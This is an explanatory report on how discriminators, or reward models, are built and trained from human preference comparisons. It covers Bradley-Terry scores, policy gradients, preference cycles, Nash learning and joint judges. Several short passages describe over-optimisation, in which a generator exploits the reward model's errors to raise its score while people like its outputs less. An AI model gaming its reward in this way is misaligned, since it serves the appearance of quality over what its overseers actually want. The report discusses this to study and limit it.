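# Discriminator design in learning from human preference comparisons

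## The generator, the discriminator and the human rater

Learning from human preference comparisons trains an AI system on people's choices between pairs of its outputs. It suits tasks, such as explaining something clearly, where nobody can write a formula for success but most people can recognize the better of two attempts. The best-known version, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), became famous with the release of ChatGPT, as Lambert (2025) recounts in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

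The generator is the model in training. It may be a language model that writes answers or a program that moves a simulated robot. Reinforcement learning specialists call it the policy, and in distillation, where one model learns from another's outputs, it is called the student. A human rater looks at two outputs for the same task and picks one, and this choice is called a comparison. The discriminator is a second neural network that learns from the comparisons to predict what raters will choose. Its predictions become the generator's training signal. Most discriminators of this kind give each output one number, which serves as the reward, and researchers usually call them reward models.

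The discriminator stands in for the human rater because reinforcement learning can take hundreds or thousands of hours of trial and error, and paying people to watch all of it would be too expensive. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) used a learned discriminator and needed human feedback on less than 1 per cent of what their system did.

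### One round of training

Suppose the prompt asks for an explanation of the tides that a ten-year-old could follow. The generator's output is partly random, so it can produce two different answers to the same prompt. Answer a describes the Moon pulling on the sea. Answer b opens with a definition of gravitational potential. The rater picks answer a. A training step then adjusts the discriminator's parameters slightly to raise the score of answer a and lower that of answer b.

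The next stage trains the generator and needs no human. The generator writes answers to a batch of prompts, the discriminator scores them, and a second training step makes the high-scoring answers more probable and the low-scoring ones less so. Some of the new answers then go to the rater in pairs, and the cycle repeats. Real systems work with batches of comparisons and need not run these steps in strict sequence. Christiano and colleagues ran the generator, the collection of human comparisons and the fitting of the discriminator in parallel, with each supplying data or updates to the next.

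This cycle is called the oversight loop, and comparisons made on the current generator's outputs are called fresh comparisons. Many developers go through the loop only once. Lambert describes the recipe for InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT, as three stages in a row. The model first imitates roughly 10,000 mostly human-written examples. A reward model then learns from comparisons on 33,000 prompts, and finally the generator trains against that reward model on 31,000 prompts. A discriminator that stays unchanged during the last stage is called a frozen discriminator. It is cheaper and simpler to run, but it leaves more room for over-optimisation, in which the discriminator's score keeps rising while people like the outputs no better, or like them less.

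### From choices to scores

A rater supplies a choice, and the generator's training needs a number. The usual bridge between them is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assumes that every output has a score r, and that the scores determine how often people prefer one output to another:

P(a preferred to b) = sigmoid(r(a) − r(b)), where sigmoid(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

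The sigmoid turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 0.5. If a scores 2 and b scores 1, the score gap is 1, and the model predicts that people will prefer a with probability 0.73. A gap of 3 gives 0.95. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings is used to estimate who will win.

The discriminator starts out with poor scores, and training improves them by reducing the cross-entropy loss, summed over all the comparisons:

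loss = −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

With scores of 2 for a and 1 for b, the loss is 0.31 if the rater picks a and 1.31 if the rater picks b. The size of the loss gradient on each score equals the probability the discriminator gave to the choice the rater did not make. If the rater picks a, as predicted, a gradient of 0.27 pushes the scores apart. If the rater picks b, a gradient of 0.73 pushes them together. Christiano and colleagues counted a tie as half a choice for each side, which pulls the two scores together, and discarded pairs that the rater could not compare.

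If 73 out of 100 raters prefer a to b, the loss is lowest when the score gap is almost exactly 1. The gap measures how reliably people choose a over b, which is not quite the same as how much better a is. A small improvement that everybody notices can produce a wider gap than a large one over which raters disagree. If all 100 raters choose a, no finite gap is best, because the loss keeps falling as the gap widens. Only the limits of the network, the other comparisons or some deliberate restraint on training will stop the gap from growing.

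Comparisons determine only the differences between scores. Scores of 102 and 101 predict the same 0.73 preference probability as scores of 2 and 1. Oakland University's *Reward Model Training Demo*, a small teaching program, also points out that adding a constant to every response's score changes no preference probability. With language models, raters compare answers to the same prompt, so one could even add 5 to the score of every answer about tides and subtract 5 from that of every answer about tax law without contradicting any comparison. A score of 2 therefore carries no information by itself, and neither does the fact that an answer about tides outscored one about tax law. The comparisons do constrain the scale of the scores. Doubling 2 and 1 to 4 and 2 would raise the prediction from 0.73 to 0.88, which the comparisons can show to be wrong. Because the zero point was arbitrary, Christiano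 and colleagues shifted and rescaled their rewards to an average of zero and a constant spread before using them.

All this assumes that one number per output is enough, which implies that if most people prefer a to b and b to c, most also prefer a to c. Lambert, in *Lecture 8*, a lecture on preference data, notes that preferences drift during labelling, depend on how the question is framed, and can form cycles when the material is complex, with a preferred to b, b to c, and c to a. A Bradley-Terry score fitted to such choices is a compromise among them. Lambert reports that almost everyone who trains on preferences uses it anyway, and reduces finer judgements such as "slightly better" to a record of which output won.

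### From scores to a changed generator

The obvious way to use the discriminator would be to ask how its score changes as the output changes, and to adjust the generator accordingly. With text this runs into trouble, because a sentence is made of separate words and there is nothing halfway between "Moon" and "gravity". The policy gradient gets around the difficulty. It needs only the score of a finished output, never the slope of the discriminator, and it changes the generator's parameters in proportion to

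(r(y) − baseline) × the gradient of log π(y)

where π(y) is the probability that the generator gives to output y. The baseline is a reference level, often the average score for that prompt. If the two answers about tides score 2 and 1, the average is 1.5, so a gets a weight of +0.5 and becomes more probable, while b gets −0.5 and becomes less so. Scores of 102 and 101 would lead to exactly the same update, which is why the arbitrary zero point does no harm here. Christiano and colleagues had a further reason for choosing policy gradients: their discriminator kept changing as new comparisons arrived, and they wanted a method that could cope with a moving reward.

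Left to itself, this procedure will push the generator towards anything that scores well, including odd outputs unlike those the raters ever saw. Developers of language models therefore usually subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. In *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) the reward takes its common form:

penalised reward = r − β × KL(generator, starting model)

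KL stands for the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another and is zero when the two are identical. The number β sets how strongly the penalty discourages this movement. When the penalised reward is at its maximum, the generator has multiplied the starting probability of each output by a factor proportional to e^(r/β). If a scores 1 higher than b, the odds of a against b go up 2.7 times when β is 1, and about 22,000 times when β is 0.1. So the penalty slows the generator's departure from its starting distribution and limits how far it goes, but a small β can still leave plenty of room to exploit the discriminator's mistakes.

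### The older game: real against generated

The word "discriminator" comes from generative adversarial networks (GANs), which Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014) introduced in *Generative Adversarial Nets*. A GAN learns to produce things that resemble a collection of real examples, photographs of faces for instance. Its generator G turns random numbers z into an image G(z). Its discriminator D looks at an image x and gives the probability D(x) that the image is real. Both networks train on one quantity, which D's updates raise and G's updates lower:

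min over G, max over D: E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

E is an average over real images in the first term and over random inputs in the second. Goodfellow and colleagues prove that the best possible discriminator compares how often an image occurs among the real examples and among the generated ones. If an image is three times as common among the real examples, D(x) is 0.75. Once the generator reproduces the real distribution exactly, D(x) is one half everywhere and the discriminator can no longer tell real images from generated ones. In practice the two networks take turns training, and in the 2014 experiments each got one update per turn.

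Both kinds of discriminator are classifiers trained with a cross-entropy loss. A GAN discriminator learns to tell real examples from generated ones. Nobody has to label them by hand, since the programmer knows which images came from the generator. The real examples also limit the generator, because a perfect GAN only matches its data. A preference discriminator learns which of two outputs people prefer, and both may come from the generator. A person has to spend a moment on each label, but no set of real examples limits the generator. People can therefore train it to do something none of them could do, as long as they can recognise progress.

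The two set-ups also differ in how adversarial they are. GAN training is a zero-sum game between the discriminator and the generator. A preference discriminator isn't rewarded for giving low scores, because its loss depends only on how well it predicts the raters' choices. Only the generator's training is adversarial, since it searches for high scores, and some of the highest may be errors. This report later considers how much this difference matters for saturation, the state in which a discriminator's verdicts are so extreme that better and worse outputs yield almost the same training signal. Hybrid set-ups also exist, in which the discriminator learns to rank a reference answer, written by a human or a stronger model, above the generator's own.

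### Three uses of the word "critic"

The word "critic" has three senses across these literatures. In work on GANs, it means the discriminator, as in Weng's *From GAN to WGAN* (2019), and especially the discriminator in a Wasserstein GAN. That network outputs a raw score instead of a probability, and the difference between its average scores on real and generated examples estimates how far apart the two distributions are. This makes it fairly similar to a reward model, since both output unbounded scores of which only the differences matter.

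In reinforcement learning, a critic estimates value, meaning how much reward is still to come at a given point in an output. This estimate is the baseline in the policy gradient. A discriminator, or reward model, scores a finished answer and learns from human choices. The critic learns from the rewards that the current generator collects, so it has to be retrained as the generator changes. A system can contain both. Christiano and colleagues trained their Atari players with advantage actor-critic, so each player had a critic to forecast reward and a separate discriminator to supply it.

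More recently, the word has come to mean a model that writes comments on an output, pointing out a bug or a false claim so that a person or another model can judge the output better. The following sections use it only in this sense.

### Where the combination came from

The idea of combining a generator, a learned discriminator and a human rater goes back to Christiano's posts on *Paul Christiano's AI control blog* in 2015 and 2016. In the copies that survive on the wiki Arbital, *Mimicry and meeting halfway* recasts the GAN with a human in place of the real data, and *Optimizing with comparisons* proposes learning to predict which of two outputs a human would prefer, then training a generator on that prediction. The 2017 paper, a joint project of OpenAI and DeepMind, showed that the proposal worked with deep neural networks on Atari games and simulated robots, one of which learned to do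 a backflip.

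## Why people are asked to compare outputs instead of scoring them

A discriminator could learn to predict scores from a rater who reads one answer at a time, giving an answer about the tides 7 out of 10, for example. Christiano considered this design in the Arbital post *Optimizing with comparisons* and found it hard to imagine scoring answers well, because how good an answer seemed to him depended on what the system was capable of and what else it might have said. Saying which of two options was better felt much easier to him.

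### What a scale demands of the rater

Scores help training only if answers that differ in some important way get clearly different scores, so the rater has to be sensitive. If an explanation and a slightly better one both get a 7, the generator gets no extra reward for producing the better one. The rater also has to be consistent, or the scores will reflect mood and memory as much as quality. Christiano saw that these requirements conflict. It is fairly easy to rate answers consistently as "good" or "bad", but that scale hides small improvements. A 100-point scale can show them but is hard to use consistently.

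Early in training, nearly every output is bad, so scores cluster at the bottom of the scale. Suppose two poor answers deserve 10 and 12 out of 100, and the rater's scores vary around those values with a standard deviation of 5. The rater will then score the worse answer higher 39 per cent of the time. A rater who sees the answers side by side can judge the difference between them directly, and Christiano expected comparisons to help most early in training.

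As the generator improves, its marks bunch at the top of the scale unless the raters become stricter. If they do, an answer that earned 80 in the first week may deserve 40 in the tenth, and a discriminator trained on both weeks' marks will get contradictory training data. In *Efficient feedback*, a post on Arbital, Christiano counts it as an advantage of comparisons that they need no such adjustment. The judgement that answer a beat answer b can still stand after standards tighten. He leaves open which kind of discriminator would work better.

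He also looked for ways to make scoring work. A rater with unlimited time could list everything the system might have done and score each output against that list, but no real rater has that much time. Alternatively, a reviewer could propose a different output, and the rater could lower the original's score if the proposal was better, but this is just an indirect way of comparing the two outputs.

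Before Christiano wrote, Shah, Parekh and colleagues tested part of this intuition in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (2014). They gave seven tasks to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. Each task went to 100 people, randomly assigned either to give numbers or to say which of two items had the larger number. The researchers then turned the numbers into comparisons and counted how often each method produced the wrong order.

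| Task | Error, comparing | Error, scoring | Median time, comparing | Median time, scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Spelling mistakes | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |
| Relevance of search results | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s |
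| Quality of advertising taglines | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |

Comparing produced less error than scoring in every task, even though two scores are enough to work out a comparison and so should in principle carry at least as much information. Shah and colleagues conclude that people do not compare by scoring each item and then checking which number is larger. The last two tasks have no correct answer, so "error" there means disagreement between raters. Comparing reduced that disagreement by only two points on taglines, the task most relevant here because it is closest to judging a chatbot's prose.

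A comparison also yields a single bit, while a score can yield more. Whether comparing or scoring gives better final estimates therefore depends on how much less noisy the comparisons are. If they are noisy enough, scoring gives better estimates. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) derives thresholds for this that depend on the two noise levels and the spread of qualities, but not on the number of items or judgements.

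### Training directly on a comparison

Christiano represents the rater's judgement as a function C(a, b) between −1 and 1, positive when a is better and negative when b is. It is antisymmetric, so C(a, b) = −C(b, a), and an output compared with itself gets 0. If raters tend to favour whichever answer comes first, one can ask in both orders and use (C(a, b) − C(b, a)) / 2. The rater can choose just +1 or −1, with 0 for a tie. When these choices are averaged over raters, C(a, b) equals 2P − 1, where P is the probability that people prefer a to b.

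To train the generator, sample two outputs a and b independently from its current version, and change its parameters to raise the expected value of C(a, b), differentiating with respect to a only. With a policy gradient, the update is proportional to

C(a, b) × the gradient of log π(a)

Output b serves as a fixed opponent during differentiation. Differentiating the expected C with respect to both outputs would give a gradient of zero, because both come from the same generator and antisymmetry makes the expected C exactly zero whatever the generator does.

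With comparisons, the standard rises as the generator improves, without anyone adjusting a scale. Suppose the generator has only two answers, *a* and *b*, which are equally probable, and *a* always beats *b*. Against a random opponent, *a* is compared with itself half the time (C = 0) and with *b* half the time (C = 1), so it averages 0.5, while *b* averages −0.5. The update therefore makes *a* more probable. Once the generator produces *a* nine times out of ten, *a* averages only 0.1 and *b* averages −0.9, because the opponent is now usually *a*.

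### When preferences run in a circle

If each output has a value V, and C(a, b) = V(a) − V(b), then V(b) doesn't affect the choice of a, so the procedure maximises V. More generally, if one output beats all the others, the optimal strategy is to produce it every time. But when people's preferences are combined, there may be no such output.

Suppose three equal groups of raters compare answers X, Y and Z. The first group prefers X to Y, the second Y to Z and the third Z to X, and each group chooses at random in the other two pairs. Overall, X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X, each two times in three. Each answer wins half its comparisons, so a Bradley-Terry model trained on equal numbers of comparisons from each pair gives them equal scores and predicts a win rate of 0.5 for every pair, instead of the true 0.67. If the raters compare X with Y more often than the other pairs, X gets the highest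 score, even though nobody's preferences have changed.

Christiano addressed this by treating C as the payoff in a zero-sum game, where two players each choose a probability distribution over outputs and one player's gain is the other's loss. At the minimax equilibrium, neither can gain by switching. In the cycle, a player who always chose X would lose to Z two times in three. The equilibrium is to choose each answer a third of the time, which wins half the time against any opponent. Christiano thought this was the only solution that could be sensible for preferences of this kind, though he added that this did not guarantee it was sensible. He was reassured that no alternative reliably outperforms an output in the equilibrium mix, because there is always some plausible opponent against which the original does better.

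He claimed that his training rule would find this equilibrium if it converged, but in the cycle it may not converge. When the generator mostly produces X, the best reply is Z. As Z becomes common, the best reply becomes Y, and then X again. One simple learning rule multiplies each answer's probability by e^(η × average C), where η is the step size, and then rescales the three probabilities to add up to 1. With very small steps, the product of the three probabilities never changes, so a generator that starts at 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 keeps a product of 0.031 and can never reach the equilibrium, where the product is 0.037. With larger steps, the product shrinks and the generator spirals outwards, towards producing one answer at a time.

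Many learning rules cycle in this way. Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras found in *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning* (2017) that, under a broad family of learning rules in zero-sum games, almost every path repeatedly returns arbitrarily close to its starting point. *Poincaré Recurrence, Cycles and Spurious Equilibria in Gradient-Descent-Ascent* (2019) reports the same behaviour in a game of rock-paper-scissors where the players adjust parameters that determine their moves indirectly, as a neural network's parameters do. The average over the whole path can still approach the equilibrium, but this helps little with a language model, because using the average would mean storing many old versions and running them together.

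There is little direct evidence of how often such cycles occur. In *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove that scores can reproduce the majority's verdict on every pair if and only if there is no cycle. They also show that, when at least three raters rank n answers at random, the probability of at least one cycle approaches 1 exponentially fast as n grows, even if some rankings are likelier than others. But real raters agree about a great deal, and a cycle among mediocre answers does little harm if everyone can see which answer is best. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) constructs cycles for its experiments from existing ratings by letting honesty decide one pair and helpfulness the next, which gives four sets of 216 to 363 cases. Because these cycles were constructed, they show how cycles can arise but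 don't measure how often they do.

### Methods that aim for the equilibrium

*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) turns Christiano's suggestion into a training method for language models. It replaces the reward model with a discriminator that reads two answers together and predicts the probability that people prefer the first. The goal is a generator that wins at least half the time against any other. This is a Nash equilibrium, which in a zero-sum game is the same as Christiano's minimax equilibrium.

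The motivating example is the cycle of X, Y and Z with one small change. If the group that prefers X to Y shrinks by one percentage point and the others grow to compensate, Y gets the highest Bradley-Terry score, and a generator that maximises the score will produce only Y. If that group grows by a point instead, the generator will produce only X. The equilibrium hardly changes, and in the first case it assigns 33.8 per cent each to X and Y and 32.3 per cent to Z. A KL penalty would also soften the jump with the reward model, but only by keeping the generator near its starting point.

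Munos and colleagues train the generator against a blend of its current version and the starting model to prevent circling. They prove that, in an idealised setting, the latest version converges to the equilibrium of a game that includes a KL penalty. They then trained models to summarise text and used the language model PaLM 2 Large to compare the summaries. A generator trained against a blend with a weight of one eighth on the starting model beat a conventional RLHF model in 59.8 per cent of comparisons. Pure self-play won 48.9 per cent, and training against the starting model alone won 14.8 per cent. They caution that these figures do not establish whether their approach is better than RLHF, because the two used different discriminators.

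Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024), in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, simplify the procedure. They sample several outputs, compare them with each other, and use each output's win rate as its reward. They prove that a single generator playing against itself is enough. Because of antisymmetry, two identical copies would face the same problem at every step and so remain identical. Christiano had remarked that one learning system could play both sides.

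Their experiments used simulated preferences and no language models. With three options and preferences in a cycle, their method found the equilibrium almost exactly, while training on a reward model typically ended with the agent choosing a single option. In another test, a simulated four-legged robot moved on a plane, and each direction lost to the one just ahead of it. The robot swept out full circles over the course of training, which matches the equilibrium on average but not at any one moment. When the experimenters flipped some choices at random, the reward model did noticeably better than their method in some environments, probably because a learned discriminator averages out noise that remains in a raw win rate.

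Much of the later work tries to make the latest version of the generator converge. A KL penalty helps, but it changes the equilibrium. Suppose a always beats b, the starting model produces each half the time, and the penalty has a weight of 0.25. The penalised equilibrium produces a only 88 per cent of the time, so a generator that always produced a would beat it 56 per cent of the time. *COMAL* (Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues, 2024) solves the penalised game, makes the solution the new starting model, and repeats. Each round brings the generator closer to the true equilibrium, or at least no further away, provided the solver is exact and the equilibrium gives some probability to every output the original model could produce. On a preference cycle of three options, it was the only method tested whose latest version converged. A small language model, Qwen2-1.5B, trained with this method for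 up to 42 rounds, won more than half its comparisons against each baseline.

Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback*, prove that an "optimistic" learning rule, which anticipates the opponent's next move, can reach the original equilibrium without a penalty. Their proof also assumes that the equilibrium uses every option. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) stabilises self-play by solving a series of easier games, an approach closer to COMAL's. Nan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization*, find that a generator that learns only from its own samples may seldom try the outputs it needs to learn about, and that the resulting losses can grow exponentially as the KL penalty weakens. They address this by adding deliberate exploration.

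The equilibrium can also be useful without any training. Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang (2026), in *Inference-Time Nash Alignment*, sample N answers to a prompt, use a learned discriminator to compare every pair, and compute the equilibrium over those N answers. The system then samples its reply from that equilibrium instead of returning the highest-scoring answer. On summaries of Reddit posts, this matched the win rate of a model trained for the purpose. However, it requires more judgements, because 16 answers need 120 comparisons but only 16 scores. *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) applies the same game to image generators.

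### What a comparison leaves out

The most common complaint about comparisons is that they don't record how strongly a rater prefers one output. Correcting dangerous medical advice counts as one win, and so does correcting a spelling mistake. If raters almost always prefer the corrected output in both cases, the Bradley-Terry model will score the two corrections about the same.

*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) proves that comparisons alone can't always identify the generator a developer would prefer. For example, one generator may do better on a medical prompt and another on a prompt about style. Two developers may agree on which answer is better for each prompt but disagree about which prompt matters more. Their comparisons will be identical, so no algorithm that sees only comparisons can pick the right generator for both. This matters only if a generator has to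 do worse on some prompts to do better on others, which happens in practice. During one training run, Whitfill and Slocum found that 27 per cent of the prompts they tracked had a higher loss than at the start, even as the overall loss fell.

In one study, researchers asked five raters how much they would pay to replace one answer with another, and collected more than 25,000 such amounts. The raters reported that this took 6 to 10 per cent longer than a plain choice. The researchers then compared direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a generator on comparisons without a separate discriminator, with a version that fits the amounts. The two ranked the better answer higher about equally often, 51.1 per cent of the time for DPO and 51.6 for the new version. When each case was weighted by what the raters would pay, the figures were 52.8 and 56.7 per cent, so the new version did better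 on the cases that raters cared about more. On questions of style, DPO did better, by 66.7 to 55.6 per cent.

This is a good argument against asking only which answer is better, but not for scoring each answer on its own, because the raters still saw two answers and priced the difference between them. Christiano's C(a, b) can also record the size of a preference, since it can take any value between −1 and 1, though he thought ±1 would do for most purposes. Developers have collected graded comparisons too. For example, Lambert mentions an eight-point scale for early versions of Claude, Anthropic's language model.

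Comparisons remove only some of the effects of raters changing over time. A rater who becomes harsher after lunch and takes ten points off every answer will still make the same choice between two answers, but one who starts to care more about brevity may choose differently, whatever the comparison format. Similar shifts can happen when language models are the judges. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) attributes apparent cycles in a model's choices to a mixture of several consistent orderings, with different orderings appearing in different samples.

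### One score for people who want different things

Disagreement between groups is a harder problem. *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* (Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues, 2023) simulates two people comparing cups of coffee at different temperatures, one who likes it iced and one who likes it hot. The data do not record who made which choice. A model trained on the pooled comparisons learns to serve lukewarm coffee, which neither of them enjoys. The researchers found the same effect in text when they simulated one rater who liked sentences of up to 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) and another who liked 30 to 50. The trained generator wrote medium-length sentences much more often than the models that stood in for either rater. When they simulated a single rater who liked both short and long sentences, the generator learned to write both, so the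 fault lay in treating two people as one. In the coffee example, they separated the two tastes without knowing who had chosen what, but the same technique failed on text.

Aiming for the equilibrium does not necessarily help. Suppose 60 per cent of customers always choose the hotter cup and 40 per cent the colder. Hot coffee then beats every alternative, so the equilibrium is to serve only hot coffee. If the groups are equal in size, every pair of cups ties, so any choice is an equilibrium, including serving only lukewarm coffee. Liu, Long and colleagues prove that, when there are no ties, the equilibrium mixes several answers if and only if no single answer beats all the others by a majority. Nash learning can therefore protect minorities when preferences form a cycle at the top, but not when a majority has a clear favourite.

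Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, ask how much average satisfaction can be lost by methods that learn from comparisons. They assume that each user has a private utility between 0 and 1 for every answer and chooses between answers according to a personal Bradley-Terry model, in which a number s sets how sharply choices respond to utility. They divide the best average utility any generator could achieve by the average utility a method achieves, in the worst case. If each user supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a ratio lower than about s/2, because anonymous choices do not reveal enough about how much people care. Nash learning attains that limit. When s = 5, a user picks the better of two answers 99 per cent of the time if their utilities differ as much as possible, and Nash learning achieves at least about two fifths of the best possible average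 utility.

A single reward model does worse. It represents what Gölz and colleagues call a "mythical user", whose tastes best explain everybody's choices. Its worst-case ratio is at least about s when the generator is unconstrained, and can grow exponentially with s when the generator has to stay close to its starting model, as in most RLHF. These bounds are for the least favourable population, and an ordinary one may lose far less. Still, they indicate that the main weakness comes from pooling different people's choices into one score, which is a decision about the discriminator rather than about what to ask the rater.

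## What the discriminator takes in and puts out

A comparison always involves two outputs, but a discriminator that learns from comparisons can judge outputs either one at a time or in pairs. It can return a score, a probability or a written judgement. Most current systems use one of these designs:

| Design | Input | Output | Training loss | Work for 16 outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar reward model | Prompt and one output | Score r | −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) | 16 passes |
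| Joint judge | Prompt and two outputs | Probability that people prefer the first | −log P(rater's choice) | 120 passes |
| Generative reward model | Prompt and usually two outputs | Reasoning, then a verdict | −log P(reasoning) − log P(verdict), or reinforcement learning that rewards correct verdicts | 120 written judgements |

### Scoring each output on its own

To build a scalar reward model, developers usually take a pretrained language model and replace the layer that predicts the next token with a scalar head. This is a linear layer that turns the network's final internal state h into a score:

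r = w · h + c

Training adjusts the weights w. The constant c cancels out of every score gap, so comparisons cannot train it.

The head reads the state at the last token, so marking the end of the output helps. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) found that a special end token improved predictions. They suggest that a word or two can reverse the meaning of a statement, and that without the marker the network has to predict whether more text will follow. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), scalar reward models range from 350 million to about 70 billion parameters.

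The network processes the chosen and rejected outputs separately, using the same weights, and only the loss combines the two scores. After training, it scores each output in one pass, so 16 outputs take 16 passes. Each pass is quick because the network can process all the tokens of a finished text in parallel, while the generator had to produce them one at a time.

### Reading two outputs together

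A joint judge receives the prompt and both outputs as a single text. In the simplest version, a language model answers "A" or "B", and the probability of "A" is the prediction. *Generative Reward Models* (Mahan, Phung and colleagues, 2024) trains such a judge with the ordinary next-token prediction loss, where the correct token is the rater's choice. Swapping the two outputs automatically flips a scalar model's prediction but may not flip a joint judge's, so developers often run the judge in both orders and average the results.

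Comparing every pair among n outputs takes n(n − 1)/2 passes, or 120 for 16 outputs. Running each pair in both orders takes 240.

A joint judge makes a separate prediction for each pair, so it can represent a cycle, such as a 67 per cent preference for X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X. Scores cannot represent a cycle, because r(X) > r(Y) > r(Z) > r(X) is impossible. Scores also constrain predictions when there is no cycle. If people prefer X to Y 73 per cent of the time and Y to Z 73 per cent of the time, both score gaps are 1, so the gap between X and Z must be 2. The model must then predict that people prefer X to Z 88 per cent of the time, whatever the raters choose.

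*Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* takes a middle way by giving each output several numbers instead of one. For example, X, Y and Z can be represented as three arrows at 120 degrees to each other, where an output wins if its opponent's arrow lies less than half a turn anticlockwise of its own. X then beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X. The method needs only 16 passes for 16 outputs, followed by a very quick calculation for each of the 120 pairs.

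Cycles in a judge's verdicts may also be mistakes, and *RRC* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) treats them that way. It asks a generative judge about each pair several times, keeps the verdicts with the clearest majorities, and overrides any verdict that would complete a cycle. This is sensible if the judge is noisy, but it would also erase a real cycle in people's preferences.

Several methods avoid comparing every pair of outputs. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026) uses the Swiss system from chess tournaments, with about log₂ n + 2 rounds, then fits Bradley-Terry scores to the results. Eight outputs need 20 comparisons instead of 28, and by the same rule 16 would need 48 instead of 120. Wang and colleagues also try comparing each output with a fixed set of "anchor" answers. The number of comparisons then grows only in proportion to the number of outputs, but with 16 outputs it is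 smaller than comparing every pair only if there are seven anchors or fewer. *RewardAnything* (2025) puts all the candidates into one prompt and has the judge rank them in a single call.

Using fewer comparisons does not always make training worse. In *Tournament-GRPO* (2026), which trains models to write long texts, a tournament took 21 calls to the judge, while comparing all pairs took 28. The generator trained with the tournament scored 52.3, against 46.3 with all pairs and 39.0 when the judge scored each text alone. *Think Before You Score* (2026), on image generation, objects that in such comparisons an output's reward depends on which other outputs it happens to be compared with. Its discriminator learns partly from pairs but scores images one at a time when it trains the generator.

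Seeing both outputs together seems to make judging easier. *OpenDeepThink* (2026) gave a language model 500 pairs of programs, one correct and one faulty. When the model saw both programs together, it picked the correct one in 86.2 per cent of pairs. When it saw them separately, it judged both correctly in 59.2 per cent of pairs, and most of its mistakes were passing faulty programs. These figures overstate the advantage of seeing both, because getting two separate verdicts right is harder than picking a winner. If a coin toss had settled the pairs in which both programs got the same verdict, separate judging would have picked the correct program in about 79 per cent of pairs.

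Ties are a particular problem for language models that write their scores as text. The judge in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) gave only about 20 different scores, so many outputs tied. A scalar head avoids this problem because its scores can differ by any amount.

### Ranked and binary training

Developers also have to choose what the discriminator learns from. Askell and colleagues asked when training on pairs of better and worse outputs beats imitating the good ones. They tested models of 13 million to 52 billion parameters on two kinds of task. In ranked tasks, such as summarising an article, outputs range from worse to better. In binary tasks, such as writing code that passes its tests, an output is either right or wrong.

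Preference training clearly beat imitation on the ranked tasks, and often gained more from larger models. The two methods differed little on the binary tasks. For code, this may be because the models had already seen so much Python that imitation was hard to beat. All the discriminators used the Bradley-Terry loss, so the experiment compares kinds of task but not losses. For a true-or-false question, they learned to score the question with the right label above the same question with the wrong one.

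Askell and colleagues also trained a GAN-style discriminator to predict whether a human or a language model wrote each token in a text. They used it to rank 100 sampled answers to each question in a few language benchmarks, and it did worse than the language model's own probabilities. The theory of GANs explains why. If people write a certain word 3 per cent of the time in some context and the model writes it 1 per cent of the time, the ideal discriminator gives that word 0.03 / (0.03 + 0.01) = 0.75. A word that both write 30 per cent of the time gets only 0.5, although people use it ten times as often. The discriminator therefore favours words that the model underuses, which are not necessarily the best ones. Multiplying the model's probability by D/(1 − D) corrects for this, since 0.01 × 0.75/0.25 = 0.03. This combination improved on the language model alone.

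A more direct test of the loss comes from Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-Based Large Language Model Alignment*. They compared the Bradley-Terry loss with plain classification, which separates each pair and labels the chosen output 1 and the rejected output 0:

loss = −log sigmoid(s(chosen)) − log(1 − sigmoid(s(rejected)))

The classifier learns how likely an output is to win in general, not how likely it is to beat a particular opponent. When two excellent answers are compared, the loser gets the same label as a terrible answer. Across more than 12,000 runs, classification still generally gave better results than Bradley-Terry. It was more robust when many labels were wrong, but Bradley-Terry did better when fewer than 10 per cent were.

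An existing reward model stood in for the human raters in these runs, and it made random errors at exactly the rates a Bradley-Terry model assumes. The classifier's advantage therefore can't be due to raters breaking that assumption. But the discriminators were small networks or decision trees that read fixed numerical summaries of the text, so the result may not carry over to a fully trained language model. (The same choice of loss arises in adversarial distillation, where a discriminator compares a student's answers with a teacher's.)

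A policy gradient uses the sizes of a discriminator's scores as well as their order. Sun and colleagues argue that a discriminator only has to put outputs in the right order, which is true of their test, where it picked the best of 500 answers. When a policy gradient weights each answer by its score minus the average, the sizes matter too. If three answers score 0, 1 and 2, the middle one gets a weight of zero. If they score 0, 1 and 10, the order is the same but the average is 3.7, so the middle answer gets a negative weight and training makes it less probable.

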